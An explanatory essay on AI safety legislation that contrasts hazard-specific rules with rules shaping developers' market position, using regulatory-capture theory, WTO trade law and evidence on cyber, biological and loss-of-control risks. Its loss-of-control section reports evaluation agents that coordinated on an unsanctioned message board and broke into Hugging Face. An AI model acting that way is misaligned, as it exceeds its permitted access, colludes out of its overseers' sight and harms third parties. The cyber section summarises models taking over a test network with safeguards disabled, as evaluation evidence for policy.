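# AI safety rules aimed at hazards and rules that shape developers' market position

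## What the two kinds of rule are and why the choice is disputed

AI safety rules are laws and regulations meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Lawmakers are mostly concerned about help with biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical systems, and AI systems that escape their operators' control. A law can target these harms directly, or it can decide which companies may have the technology. The choice affects both public safety and the fortunes of the leading AI companies, so people often disagree about which kind of rule to adopt even when they agree about the danger.

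Suppose a legislature worries that a model could guide someone with little training through making a pathogen. One law could require any developer whose model reaches a set level of skill in biology to test it for misuse, and not release it if it fails. Another could make it illegal to train such a model without a licence, and name the three or four companies allowed one. Under the first law, a new company whose model passed the test could sell it, but under the second it could not, however safe the model was.

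A hazard is a specific way a model could cause serious harm. The testing law is a hazard-specific rule because evidence of a named harm triggers it, and it applies to any developer whose model poses that harm. The licensing law is a position-shaping rule, which works by setting who may build, hold, sell or use advanced models, or the terms on which they compete.

Frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest level of capability, have the most at stake. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. Much of their cheaper competition comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that open-weight models trailed the leading closed American models by just over four months. Open-weight models also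 raise a safety problem, since users can remove the refusals a developer trained in, and nobody can recall the weights once copies are circulating. A rule that limits who may hold a model could end open-weight release, because such a release lets anyone hold the model.

Even the testing law can affect developers' market position by creating a barrier to entry, which is a cost or restriction that newcomers face and established firms either don't face or have already met. If the biological tests cost, say, $5 million, a company with billions in revenue will hardly notice, but a twenty-person start-up may never open. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, raised this objection to a plan from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports Sacks's argument that large labs can absorb such fixed costs and the makers of small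 custom models cannot. It also reports the usual reply from safety advocates that small models can be dangerous too, particularly those that people download and customise. A test can be worth having even if it reduces the number of developers.

### Why firms sometimes want regulation

The suspicion that safety rules serve the firms they bind is much older than AI. When rules or regulators are bent to serve the firms they should restrain, it is usually called regulatory capture. The classic source is George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never uses the phrase. Stigler, a University of Chicago economist, held that industries generally acquire regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit.

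Stigler's argument starts from the government's power to coerce, which no company has. An industry could ask the government for cash, but new firms would then enter to claim a share. Limits on entry avoid this problem. His example was the American quota on oil imports, which he estimated cost consumers $5 billion or more a year. He reckoned that $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry, except that existing refiners would have had to share it with every newcomer.

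Stigler predicted from this that any industry with enough political power will try to control who enters it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let any new trunk carrier start since the board's creation in 1938. The number of federally licensed interstate trucking firms fell steadily for decades while the freight they carried grew enormously. Stigler argued that voters put up with this because they never vote on it. He thought a direct and informed vote would have thrown out the oil quotas, but voters have to leave such questions to representatives with wide discretion.

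Stigler acknowledged that some regulation simply burdens an industry, as heavy taxes on whiskey do, but he treated those cases as exceptions to his theory. A retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Stigler's own figures are also evidence against the idea that capture always favours the biggest firms. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners got import rights equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest got 3.8 percent, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. The same influence may partly explain the lighter duties for small developers in current AI bills.

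The economist Sam Peltzman later offered a less absolute version, which fits AI better. As Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) explains, Peltzman accepts that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still hurt competition. Proving to the US Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and large established firms can afford it far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but their compliance costs led many smaller banks to leave the business. A duty to test AI models for biological misuse could easily improve safety and hurt competition in the same way.

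Bruce Yandle, another economist, described how rules of this sort win support. While reviewing proposed federal regulations in the 1970s, Yandle was surprised to meet industry representatives who feared that the government might drop costly rules. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains their fear by comparison with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because their legal competitors must close for a day. The Baptists argue for the laws in public, while the bootleggers quietly spend some of their expected profits on political support for them.

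Bootleggers care far more about a rule's wording than its principle. Yandle observed in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that they would have no use for a ban on Sunday drinking, though Baptists might welcome one. His best example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required expensive scrubbers at every new coal-fired power plant, including plants that burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did the producers of dirty eastern coal, because the requirement removed much of the advantage held by their western rivals, whose coal was cleaner. Yandle listed some signs of such a coalition, including exemptions for existing firms and stricter limits for new ones.

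The R Street Institute, a think tank that prefers private governance to new regulation, has applied the story to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and the leading developers as the bootleggers. It accepts that many advocates are sincere. It expects regulatory capture because developers face strong price competition (it estimates that quality-adjusted prices have fallen about 80 percent since 2023) and because regulators need the developers' expertise to write the rules. This account of the incentives seems largely right. But the same coalition would form behind a good rule that was expensive to comply with, so legislators can't judge whether a rule is good by whether such a coalition supports it.

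### Sincere belief and commercial interest

Public debate about AI rules repeatedly turns into debate about whether AI companies are sincere. Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Institute Europe, told Tom's Hardware that he thinks many of the companies' safety views are genuine, but also that OpenAI and Anthropic are commercially vulnerable to cheaper models. Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, finds the timing of calls to slow down "very suspicious" but still believes the companies worry about the risks.

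The same rule can address a hazard and improve a developer's market position. People who think a technology is dangerous may start a company to build it carefully, and that company pays for safety testing from the beginning. When the law later requires the same testing of everyone, the company gets a rule it believes in, while its rivals take on an expense it already had.

Critics who warn of capture also disagree about whether the rules would be too heavy or too weak. Sacks fears rules so heavy that start-ups cannot meet them. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, fear rules so weak that companies continue to act dangerously with official approval, as Common Dreams (2026) reports. In the same article, Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the legal institute LawAI, complains that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted would have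 restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Bullock's complaint would imply that the company's interest lies in less regulation than its chief executive asks for, while Sacks's would imply that it lies in more.

A rule's merits therefore don't depend on its backers' motives. The scrubber requirement had the same effect on a plant burning clean coal whether the rule's backers wanted cleaner air or wanted to protect eastern mines. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) spends much of its length tracing money from Anthropic's investors to safety groups, but its best argument is that a large company can easily afford an audit and a start-up cannot. That argument would hold even if none of the funding ties existed. Knowing the backers' motives can still help a reader decide which clauses to examine more closely.

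### The main positions

Von Thun comes close to the view that rules should target hazards and disturb the market as little as possible. He points to the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risks to evaluate and secure those models and report serious incidents. He also wants competition rules, and warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* suggests a check that fits this view, which is whether a new lab can read its obligations, budget for them and meet them before its capital runs out. But thorough testing costs money, and a rule that every newcomer can afford may be too weak for the hazard.

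Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants binding oversight of the largest developers. His FRONTIER Act would require risk-management plans, incident reports and independent audits, with duties that grow with the size of the company, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The heaviest duty, continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation, would fall only on companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for regulating companies because technical thresholds for models go out of date quickly and much of the risk now comes from the software and computing power around a model. Focusing oversight on the largest companies spares start-ups,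 which answers part of Sacks's complaint, but it could miss a small company with a dangerous model.

Others would limit who holds advanced models, because each additional holder is one more place where someone could steal a model, misuse it or lose control of it. OpenAI takes this position at least towards China, and reportedly supports a push in Congress to restrict Chinese access to advanced AI chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes one measure under discussion, the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Within the United States, similar reasoning lay behind Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model. In June 2026 OpenAI apparently limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. The policy writer Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*,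 called the arrangement de facto licensing and complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to qualify.

Critics of this approach accept part of its premise. Anton Leicht, in *Locked Down*, considers the security risks real but fears that the response will entrench a dangerous concentration of power. Frazier (2026), in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, concedes that having many labs may make model theft or loss of control more likely. He still prefers competition because he thinks concentration guarantees stagnation, as he believes it did in the telegraph and drug industries, though two industries are weak evidence for a guarantee.

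The Townhall column represents the view that AI needs little new regulation and that liability should follow harm. Liability grows with what a product does, whereas an audit costs a small firm nearly as much as a large one. Ball developed a fuller version of this position in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* (October 2025). Under his proposal, courts would apply existing common law to actual harms, large developers would disclose how they manage risk, and states would hold off on several kinds of AI law for three years. This approach is attractive for ordinary harms but much less so for a pandemic, because the damages would exceed what any company could pay, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a developer that does not expect to survive one.

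Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence outright. Their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. On a broad reading, this definition might already cover some existing systems. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place, and would punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. In September, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, but Democrats won both chambers in November.

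### From transparency laws to the proposals of November 2026

In 2025 California and New York adopted transparency laws for large developers, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, both backed by Anthropic (The Decoder, *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, 2026). In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release (ExecutiveGov, *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*), and Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency was no longer enough. Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a discussion draft on June 4, and Obernolte introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act on July 23 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In September Amodei called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability growth so that safety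 work can keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). That month Sanders and Casar also announced their proposed ban on artificial superintelligence, and the leading labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House. On November 30 Amodei outlined principles for federal legislation (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Trahan was reportedly rewriting the FRONTIER Act that month.

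## How to tell which kind a rule is

The motives of a rule's backers don't determine which kind of rule it is, so a reader has to classify it from its text, mostly by asking five questions.

1. Which harm does the rule name? "Help with making a pathogen" is specific enough to test for, while "powerful AI" is not. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for policymakers, points out that the media describe both Colorado's law on biased automated decisions and California's SB 53 as landmark AI legislation, although the two laws address completely different harms.
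2. Does the rule treat an equally dangerous model from another maker the same way? To answer this, hold the danger fixed and change the developer's name, size or country.
3. Does the duty end when the hazard does? It may end for one model, when the developer adds a working safeguard, or for everyone, when a review finds that the danger has passed.
4. Can a newcomer comply by being safe? Some rules ask for safety work that any competent firm could do. Under others, no amount of safety work is enough.
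5. Would a less restrictive measure reduce the harm as much? If so, the extra restriction needs some other explanation, and protecting someone's market position is an obvious candidate.

The questions about other makers and newcomers matter most, because a position-shaping rule works by treating developers differently. The question about lighter measures isn't enough to classify a rule, since a hazard-specific rule may also be more burdensome than necessary.

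| | EU ban on "nudification" apps | Biological-misuse testing before release | Licence limited to named companies | Ban on publishing weights above a set model size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm named | Sexual images made without consent; child sexual abuse material | Help with biological weapons | Often only "powerful AI" | Misuse of open models in general |
| Same danger, same treatment? | Yes | Yes, if it covers every model with the skill | No | No: a small dangerous model escapes |
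| Ends with the hazard? | Yes, for a system with adequate safeguards | Yes, for a model that passes | No | No |
| Can a newcomer comply by being safe? | Yes | Yes, if it can pay for the test | No | No, only by staying small or closed |
| Would a lighter measure do as well? | Probably not | Probably not | Yes, unless the number of holders is itself the danger | Probably: a ban tied to test results |
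| Result | Hazard-specific | Hazard-specific, with a cost of entry | Position-shaping | Position-shaping, with a safety aim |

### The four results explained

The European Union's nudification ban is a good model of a narrow rule. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added it to the AI Act's prohibited practices, and it began to apply on December 2, 2026. A provider breaks the ban by marketing a system intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. A provider also breaks it if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Providers may still develop the underlying ability to generate images. A business or person using the system breaks the ban only by using it to make the forbidden material.

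The law applies regardless of who built the system. A start-up can comply by cleaning its training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering prompts and outputs. The law makes some allowance for open-source releases, since regulators must consider how a provider distributed a system when they judge what it should have done about later misuse. Markéta Gregorová, a member of the European Parliament, told Tech Policy Press that the cost would be minimal for most providers because they already have such measures (*EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*). A newcomer would still have to build them. The law also expects safeguards to match the state of the art, and the biggest companies could raise that standard.

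A lighter rule would leave the apps alone and require websites to take the images down once someone notifies them, as the American TAKE IT DOWN Act does. In Mediafax's *UE interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” cu inteligență artificială* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argues that removing content after the harm is done is nowhere near enough. This seems right, since a victim can't undo the first round of sharing. But how heavy the ban is will depend on what counts as "reasonable and adequate". According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), the Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027, and fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

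Similar reasoning applies to biological testing. LawAI considers preventive rules most valuable where harm is irreversible, and incident reports would come too late for a pandemic. The same primer warns that preventive rules can easily be too broad, because detailed knowledge of virology helps vaccine makers as well as attackers. A well-designed test would therefore measure how much a model helps with the steps towards a weapon, rather than its general knowledge of biology. The law should also require periodic review. If better ventilation and faster vaccines (two defences LawAI mentions) reduced the danger enough, a permanent testing duty would burden developers without improving safety.

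The licence fails because a company outside the list cannot qualify for it. Some researchers have proposed a different licence, which the government would require for any training run above a set amount of computing power, much as it licenses aerospace and nuclear firms. That licence would pass the test on newcomers if any company could get one by meeting a published safety standard.

A 2026 US order had elements of both kinds of rule. According to a July column in Business Standard, the Commerce Department reportedly told Anthropic to cut off non-US citizens from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. After negotiations, the government lifted the controls on Fable 5, which had more safety guardrails. Mythos 5 stayed restricted to specific partners on strict terms. Guardrails were enough to get the controls on Fable 5 lifted, as they would be under a hazard-specific rule, but access to Mythos 5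 depended on who the user was.

The weights ban is the hardest of the four to classify. It names no company, and there is a good reason to treat open release differently from closed release, because open weights can't be recalled. But that doesn't explain why the rule should depend on size. LawAI notes that restrictions on computing power fail to catch lesser models that can do serious harm because of more efficient methods, and a limit on model size has the same weakness. It would let a developer publish a small model that is good at designing pathogens but not a huge one that only forecasts the weather. Even a developer that had shown its large model to be harmless couldn't publish it, and rivals selling closed models would have one less competitor. Lawmakers could fix much of this by banning publication only of models that fail a misuse test with their refusals removed. Open developers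 would still bear more of the burden, but they could comply by making their models safe.

### Aim, mechanism and side effects

A sceptic could accept all four results and still deny that there are two distinct kinds of rule. Biological testing raises costs for start-ups and so affects the market, while the weights ban may come from a sincere fear of misuse. LawAI gives this view some support by placing every intervention it discusses on a spectrum from centralising the industry to decentralising it, and by observing that keeping dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands often requires centralised power. Motives are also hard to separate. The Business Standard column argues that most past trade restrictions supposedly driven by security were really mercantilism, the use of trade policy to enrich one's own country. It stops short of saying the same about AI, partly because China was considering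 export limits on its own best models, which would sacrifice some of its economic influence.

Only a rule's mechanism, meaning how it is supposed to prevent harm, determines which kind of rule it is. The kind does not depend on the rule's aim, which is the harm it is meant to prevent, or on its side effects, which are whatever else it changes.

One way to tell how a rule protects the public is to imagine that ten new developers enter the market and all do the required safety work. Biological testing would protect the public just as well as before, because the newcomers would test their models too. The licence would keep those ten companies out, so any protection it gives the public comes from excluding them. Chip export controls also work by exclusion, since they deny a country the hardware regardless of how the country plans to use it.

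This distinction blurs at the extreme. A biological test that cost $500 million would exclude nearly every developer, and lawmakers who chose it over an equally good $5 million test would have difficulty claiming the exclusion was accidental. This is why the list includes the question about lighter measures.

Saying that a rule shapes developers' market position doesn't refute it, but it changes what the rule's supporters have to prove. Supporters of a biological test for models need to show that it catches dangerous ones. To defend a licence limited to a list of companies, supporters need to show that having fewer holders reduces harm and that the right companies are on the list.

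### How trade law handles the same problem

Governments have argued about this question in trade for decades. A country that bans a foreign food as unsafe may be protecting its citizens' health or its farmers' income, and the ban can look the same either way. The World Trade Organization (WTO) deals with such bans through the 1994 *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (the SPS Agreement), which covers food safety and animal and plant health.

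Each country may choose how much protection it wants, including more than international standards provide, but the measures it uses are restricted. A measure must be based on scientific principles and a risk assessment, and a country generally may not keep it without sufficient evidence. The measure may not discriminate arbitrarily between countries with similar conditions or serve as a disguised restriction on trade. An importing country must also accept an exporter's different safety methods if the exporter objectively shows that they achieve the required protection. This requirement is similar to a test of whether a newcomer can comply with a rule by being safe.

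Article 5.6 forbids measures that restrict trade more than the chosen level of protection requires. Under its footnote, a measure fails only if a reasonably available alternative achieves the same level of protection and is significantly less restrictive. A critic therefore can't defeat a ban by pointing to a less restrictive rule that protects people less. To use this test against the weights ban, a critic would have to show that regulators can run misuse tests on open models, that the tests would protect the public as well as the size limit does, and that many more developers could then publish.

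Article 5.7 of the WTO's Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures lets a country act provisionally on the pertinent information it has when the evidence is insufficient. The country must then seek the missing information and review the measure within a reasonable period. An AI rule modeled on this article would specify what evidence is missing, who must collect it, and the date for review.

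### The EC–Hormones dispute

The European Communities (EC), a forerunner of today's EU, began restricting growth hormones in farm animals in 1981 and fully banned their use for growth promotion in 1988. The ban applied to both European and imported meat. The United States and Canada, whose farmers used the hormones much more, challenged it at the WTO. A panel ruled against the EC in 1997, and the WTO Appellate Body issued the final decision in *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998).

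The ban failed because the evidence for it was too general. The EC relied heavily on 1987 reviews by the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which indicated that these types of hormones could cause cancer but had not examined the residues left in meat from treated cattle. Studies that had examined the residues found the meat safe if farmers followed good veterinary practice. One scientist, Dr Lucier, estimated that of about 110,000 breast cancers among every million women, one would come from eating treated meat. But he did not base the estimate on research into such residues, and the Appellate Body held that it could not outweigh the studies that had examined them.

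The EC needed to show only a rational relationship between its ban and an assessment of the particular risk. The assessment did not have to reflect majority scientific opinion or find a risk above some minimum size. A legislature would repeat the EC's mistake if it justified a ban on publishing large models by citing general evidence that AI can teach biology.

The Appellate Body was more lenient about motive. The panel had inferred a disguised trade barrier partly because the EC had surplus beef to get rid of and the ban cost European farmers less, since they had treated a much smaller share of their cattle with hormones. The EC also allowed unlimited residues of the piglet growth promoters carbadox and olaquindox, but none from the hormones. The Appellate Body agreed that this last difference was unjustifiable but refused to infer protectionism, because European farmers had to obey the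 same ban and the legislative documents showed real public anxiety, including over black-market veterinary drugs. It treated the uneven cost much like a side effect. Although the judges believed in the EC's aim, the EC lost because its evidence was inadequate.

The EC might have done better under Article 5.7, but it expressly declined to invoke it. Invoking it would have meant treating the ban as provisional and continuing to look for evidence. The EC argued instead that precaution was already a general rule of international law. The Appellate Body left that question open and held that precaution could not override the duty to assess the risk, though it accepted that responsible governments often act cautiously when damage may be irreversible. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI, arguing that states can justify restrictive safety measures without scientific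 certainty. It cites a later WTO ruling on asbestos that let governments rely in good faith on a minority view from qualified and respected scientists.

The EU kept the ban after losing the case. According to the European Commission's *WT/DS48* case page, the United States and Canada retaliated from July 1999 by suspending trade concessions worth US$116.8 million and C$11.3 million. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* (2014) found that the ban was still in place sixteen years after the ruling and that the two sides still disagreed about the science.

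### Where the comparison with AI fails

Trade law's questions transfer to AI much better than the law itself. Sekine (2024), in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, concludes that WTO rules are not suited to governing AI and that the EU's AI Act is difficult to evaluate under them. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* lists some of the obstacles, including unsettled terminology and competing standards from different organisations. The lack of an agreed standard is a serious problem because, under the SPS Agreement, a measure is presumed lawful if it conforms to international standards. For five of the six hormones, the judges could at least start from standards set by the Codex Alimentarius, the international food standards body.

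Oestradiol's chemistry also stayed the same throughout the case, which took about twenty months from the first panel's creation to the final ruling. Developers now release several AI models in that time, and users can change what an open model does by training it further. Even for food, *Disciplining Health Regulations through the World Trade Organization's Agreement* argues that the scientific test should give more recognition to subjectivity and uncertainty in science. This criticism applies more strongly to AI, where researchers are still working out how to measure the hazards.

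AI companies also hold much of the evidence about their own models. A similar problem arose with melengestrol acetate, one of the six hormones, when the United States and Canada declined to submit any assessment of it because the material they knew of was proprietary and confidential. The EC lost on that hormone too, because it had no risk assessment. If AI law worked this way, a developer could defeat a rule by keeping its test results secret. A hazard-specific rule for AI must therefore require developers to show those results to the regulator.

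The SPS Agreement's ban on discrimination is also limited because it compares countries, not companies. A rule could treat American, Chinese and French developers identically even if only the three richest companies in the world could meet it, and those companies might be from different countries. Such a rule would raise little concern under trade law's test for discrimination, so a legislature has to consider separately whether newcomers could comply.

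## How much evidence of a hazard a rule needs

The EC lost the hormones case because its evidence did not address the particular risk from residues in meat. For an AI rule, the particular risk is usually the marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with other models and tools. For example, a rule against chatbots explaining how to pick a lock would prevent very few burglaries, since anyone can already learn it from YouTube videos.

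### How to estimate marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for estimating marginal risk, adapted from how security specialists analyse threats to computers. Its six steps can be reduced to four, plus a statement of assumptions.

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. "Cybersecurity" is too vague, because finding flaws in software and writing malware are separate threats.
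2. Describe what attackers can already do without the model, and what already stops them.
3. Estimate how much the model adds to what attackers can do.
4. Estimate how much harm would remain after defenders adapt, possibly with AI of their own.

Suppose criminals break into 100 small companies a year. A new model would let them break into 160, but companies could use the same model to find and fix their own weaknesses, which would bring the number down to 120. The marginal risk is 20 break-ins a year. Someone who cited all 120 as a reason to restrict the model would exaggerate the benefit of restricting it sixfold.

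The assumptions behind a risk assessment can matter as much as its steps. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open-weight models added considerable risk of fake sexual images, because people with no expertise could use them to depict specific victims. They rated the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws as low. At the time they knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used open models this way. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved.

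Models have improved greatly since then, so the cyber assessment needs redoing. It also needs to account for improvements in open-weight models, which anyone can download. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones on cyber tasks, and its later tests showed a narrower gap. Once people can download a model with a given skill, restricting a closed model with the same skill prevents little harm.

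Comparing each new model only with those already available can hide a large cumulative increase in risk. If ten successive models each raise the number of successful attacks by 10 percent, no single release looks alarming, yet the number ends up about 2.6 times as high. A regulator therefore needs to compare a model with its current rivals, to see what restricting it would achieve, and also with what was available at a fixed date, such as before capable models existed, to see how dangerous the technology has become.

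Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that even a careful estimate made with the method does not weigh a model's benefits against its risks and cannot account for threats that nobody has thought of.

### Cyberattacks

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) contains the best recent evidence about cyberattacks. Zero Energy is the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network's defences included signed or encrypted internal traffic, protective software and a dedicated workstation for administrators. AISI had planted a way into its earlier test networks but did not do so for Zero Energy.

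Each model started with network access but no login credentials. AISI told it only to gain control of the research division's Windows systems by recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

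Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed. As recently as April, AISI had reported the first success on a much easier network, which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took over in 3 of 10 attempts.

The test was easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and no security staff watched the network or responded. It also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because it did not work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services immediately, so they did not have to break in from outside. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. But AISI regards the results as a minimum, since a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide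 could improve them.

As a measure of marginal risk, the test is strong evidence that the models add capability, but weak evidence of how much harm remains after defences are taken into account. Skilled intruders could already take over company networks, but a criminal who can do it for $168 no longer needs to hire them. The test does not show whether the models would get past a competent security team. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He thought the newest models could probably compromise some British organisations unaided, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. He also expects open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, to reach this level during 2027.

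Records of actual attacks are more reassuring. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software flaws published in 2026 by November 13. Another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI, yet the share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 percent. The share was similar for flaws found with AI in the first half of the year. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061, or 1.3 percent. Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher behind that figure, concluded that frontier models were, for now, more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

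But harm can rise even when the share of flaws exploited stays steady. If attackers exploited 1.4 percent of each year's flaws, the number exploited would have risen from about 670 to about 1,400. The true increase may be smaller, because the number exploited within a month of publication held at about 200 in the first half of 2026. But attackers also became faster, and the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. A count of exploited flaws also misses intruders who get in through a stolen password or a badly configured network.

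The timing matters even more, because the half-year figures come from before either Astra model was public. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at about the time VulnCheck's count passed 100,000. The figures are good evidence that earlier models did not cause a wave of successful attacks, but they provide very little evidence about the models that took over Zero Energy.

### Biological weapons

Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen, so they test them on safer work that needs similar skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Its 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They were given tasks resembling the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use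 the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no instruction in the laboratory work. They had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

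The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI completed them (5.2 percent), compared with five without it (6.6 percent). The difference was not significant. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Nine successes are too few to rule out much, though. The researchers had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. So few did that, by their calculation, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Pooling the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. People with AI also tended to get further before failing, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.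 So mid-2025 models did not make beginners into virologists, but they may well have helped a little.

The trial is a poor guide to what current models can do. For most of the trial, which ended in August 2025, participants used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Those models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, a weakness that newer biology tools have already reduced. The participants were also inexperienced, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

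Tests on a computer have more worrying results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. One likely reason these results are more worrying is that answering a question about cell culture does not require the manual skill to keep cells alive. If so, a rule based only on computer tests would rest on an overestimate of what beginners can do today. The overestimate would shrink if automated laboratories took over more of the manual work.

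### Loss of control

During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 joined the attack.

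For this hazard, there is hardly any baseline to subtract when estimating marginal risk. Ordinary software does not decide to attack a company without being told to, so nearly all of the risk comes from the models. The break-in also wasn't the only incident of unsanctioned behaviour, since AISI has reported another from its own cyber tests. Estimating the remaining harm is harder, because a break-in during an evaluation gives little idea of how often agents would do this elsewhere or how much damage they would cause.

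### Who should bear the burden of proof

Many people think governments should wait for better evidence than this before they restrict AI. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks, he said AI policy must rest on empirical evidence and science. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers argued that year that policymakers should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal" rules. Martin Casado, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted governments to keep to existing regulation until they understood how much more risk AI poses than ordinary computer systems.

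Their caution makes the most sense for rules that are hard to reverse. A ban based on a false alarm deprives people of useful tools, and any company that gains from the ban will defend it long after people have stopped worrying about the hazard.

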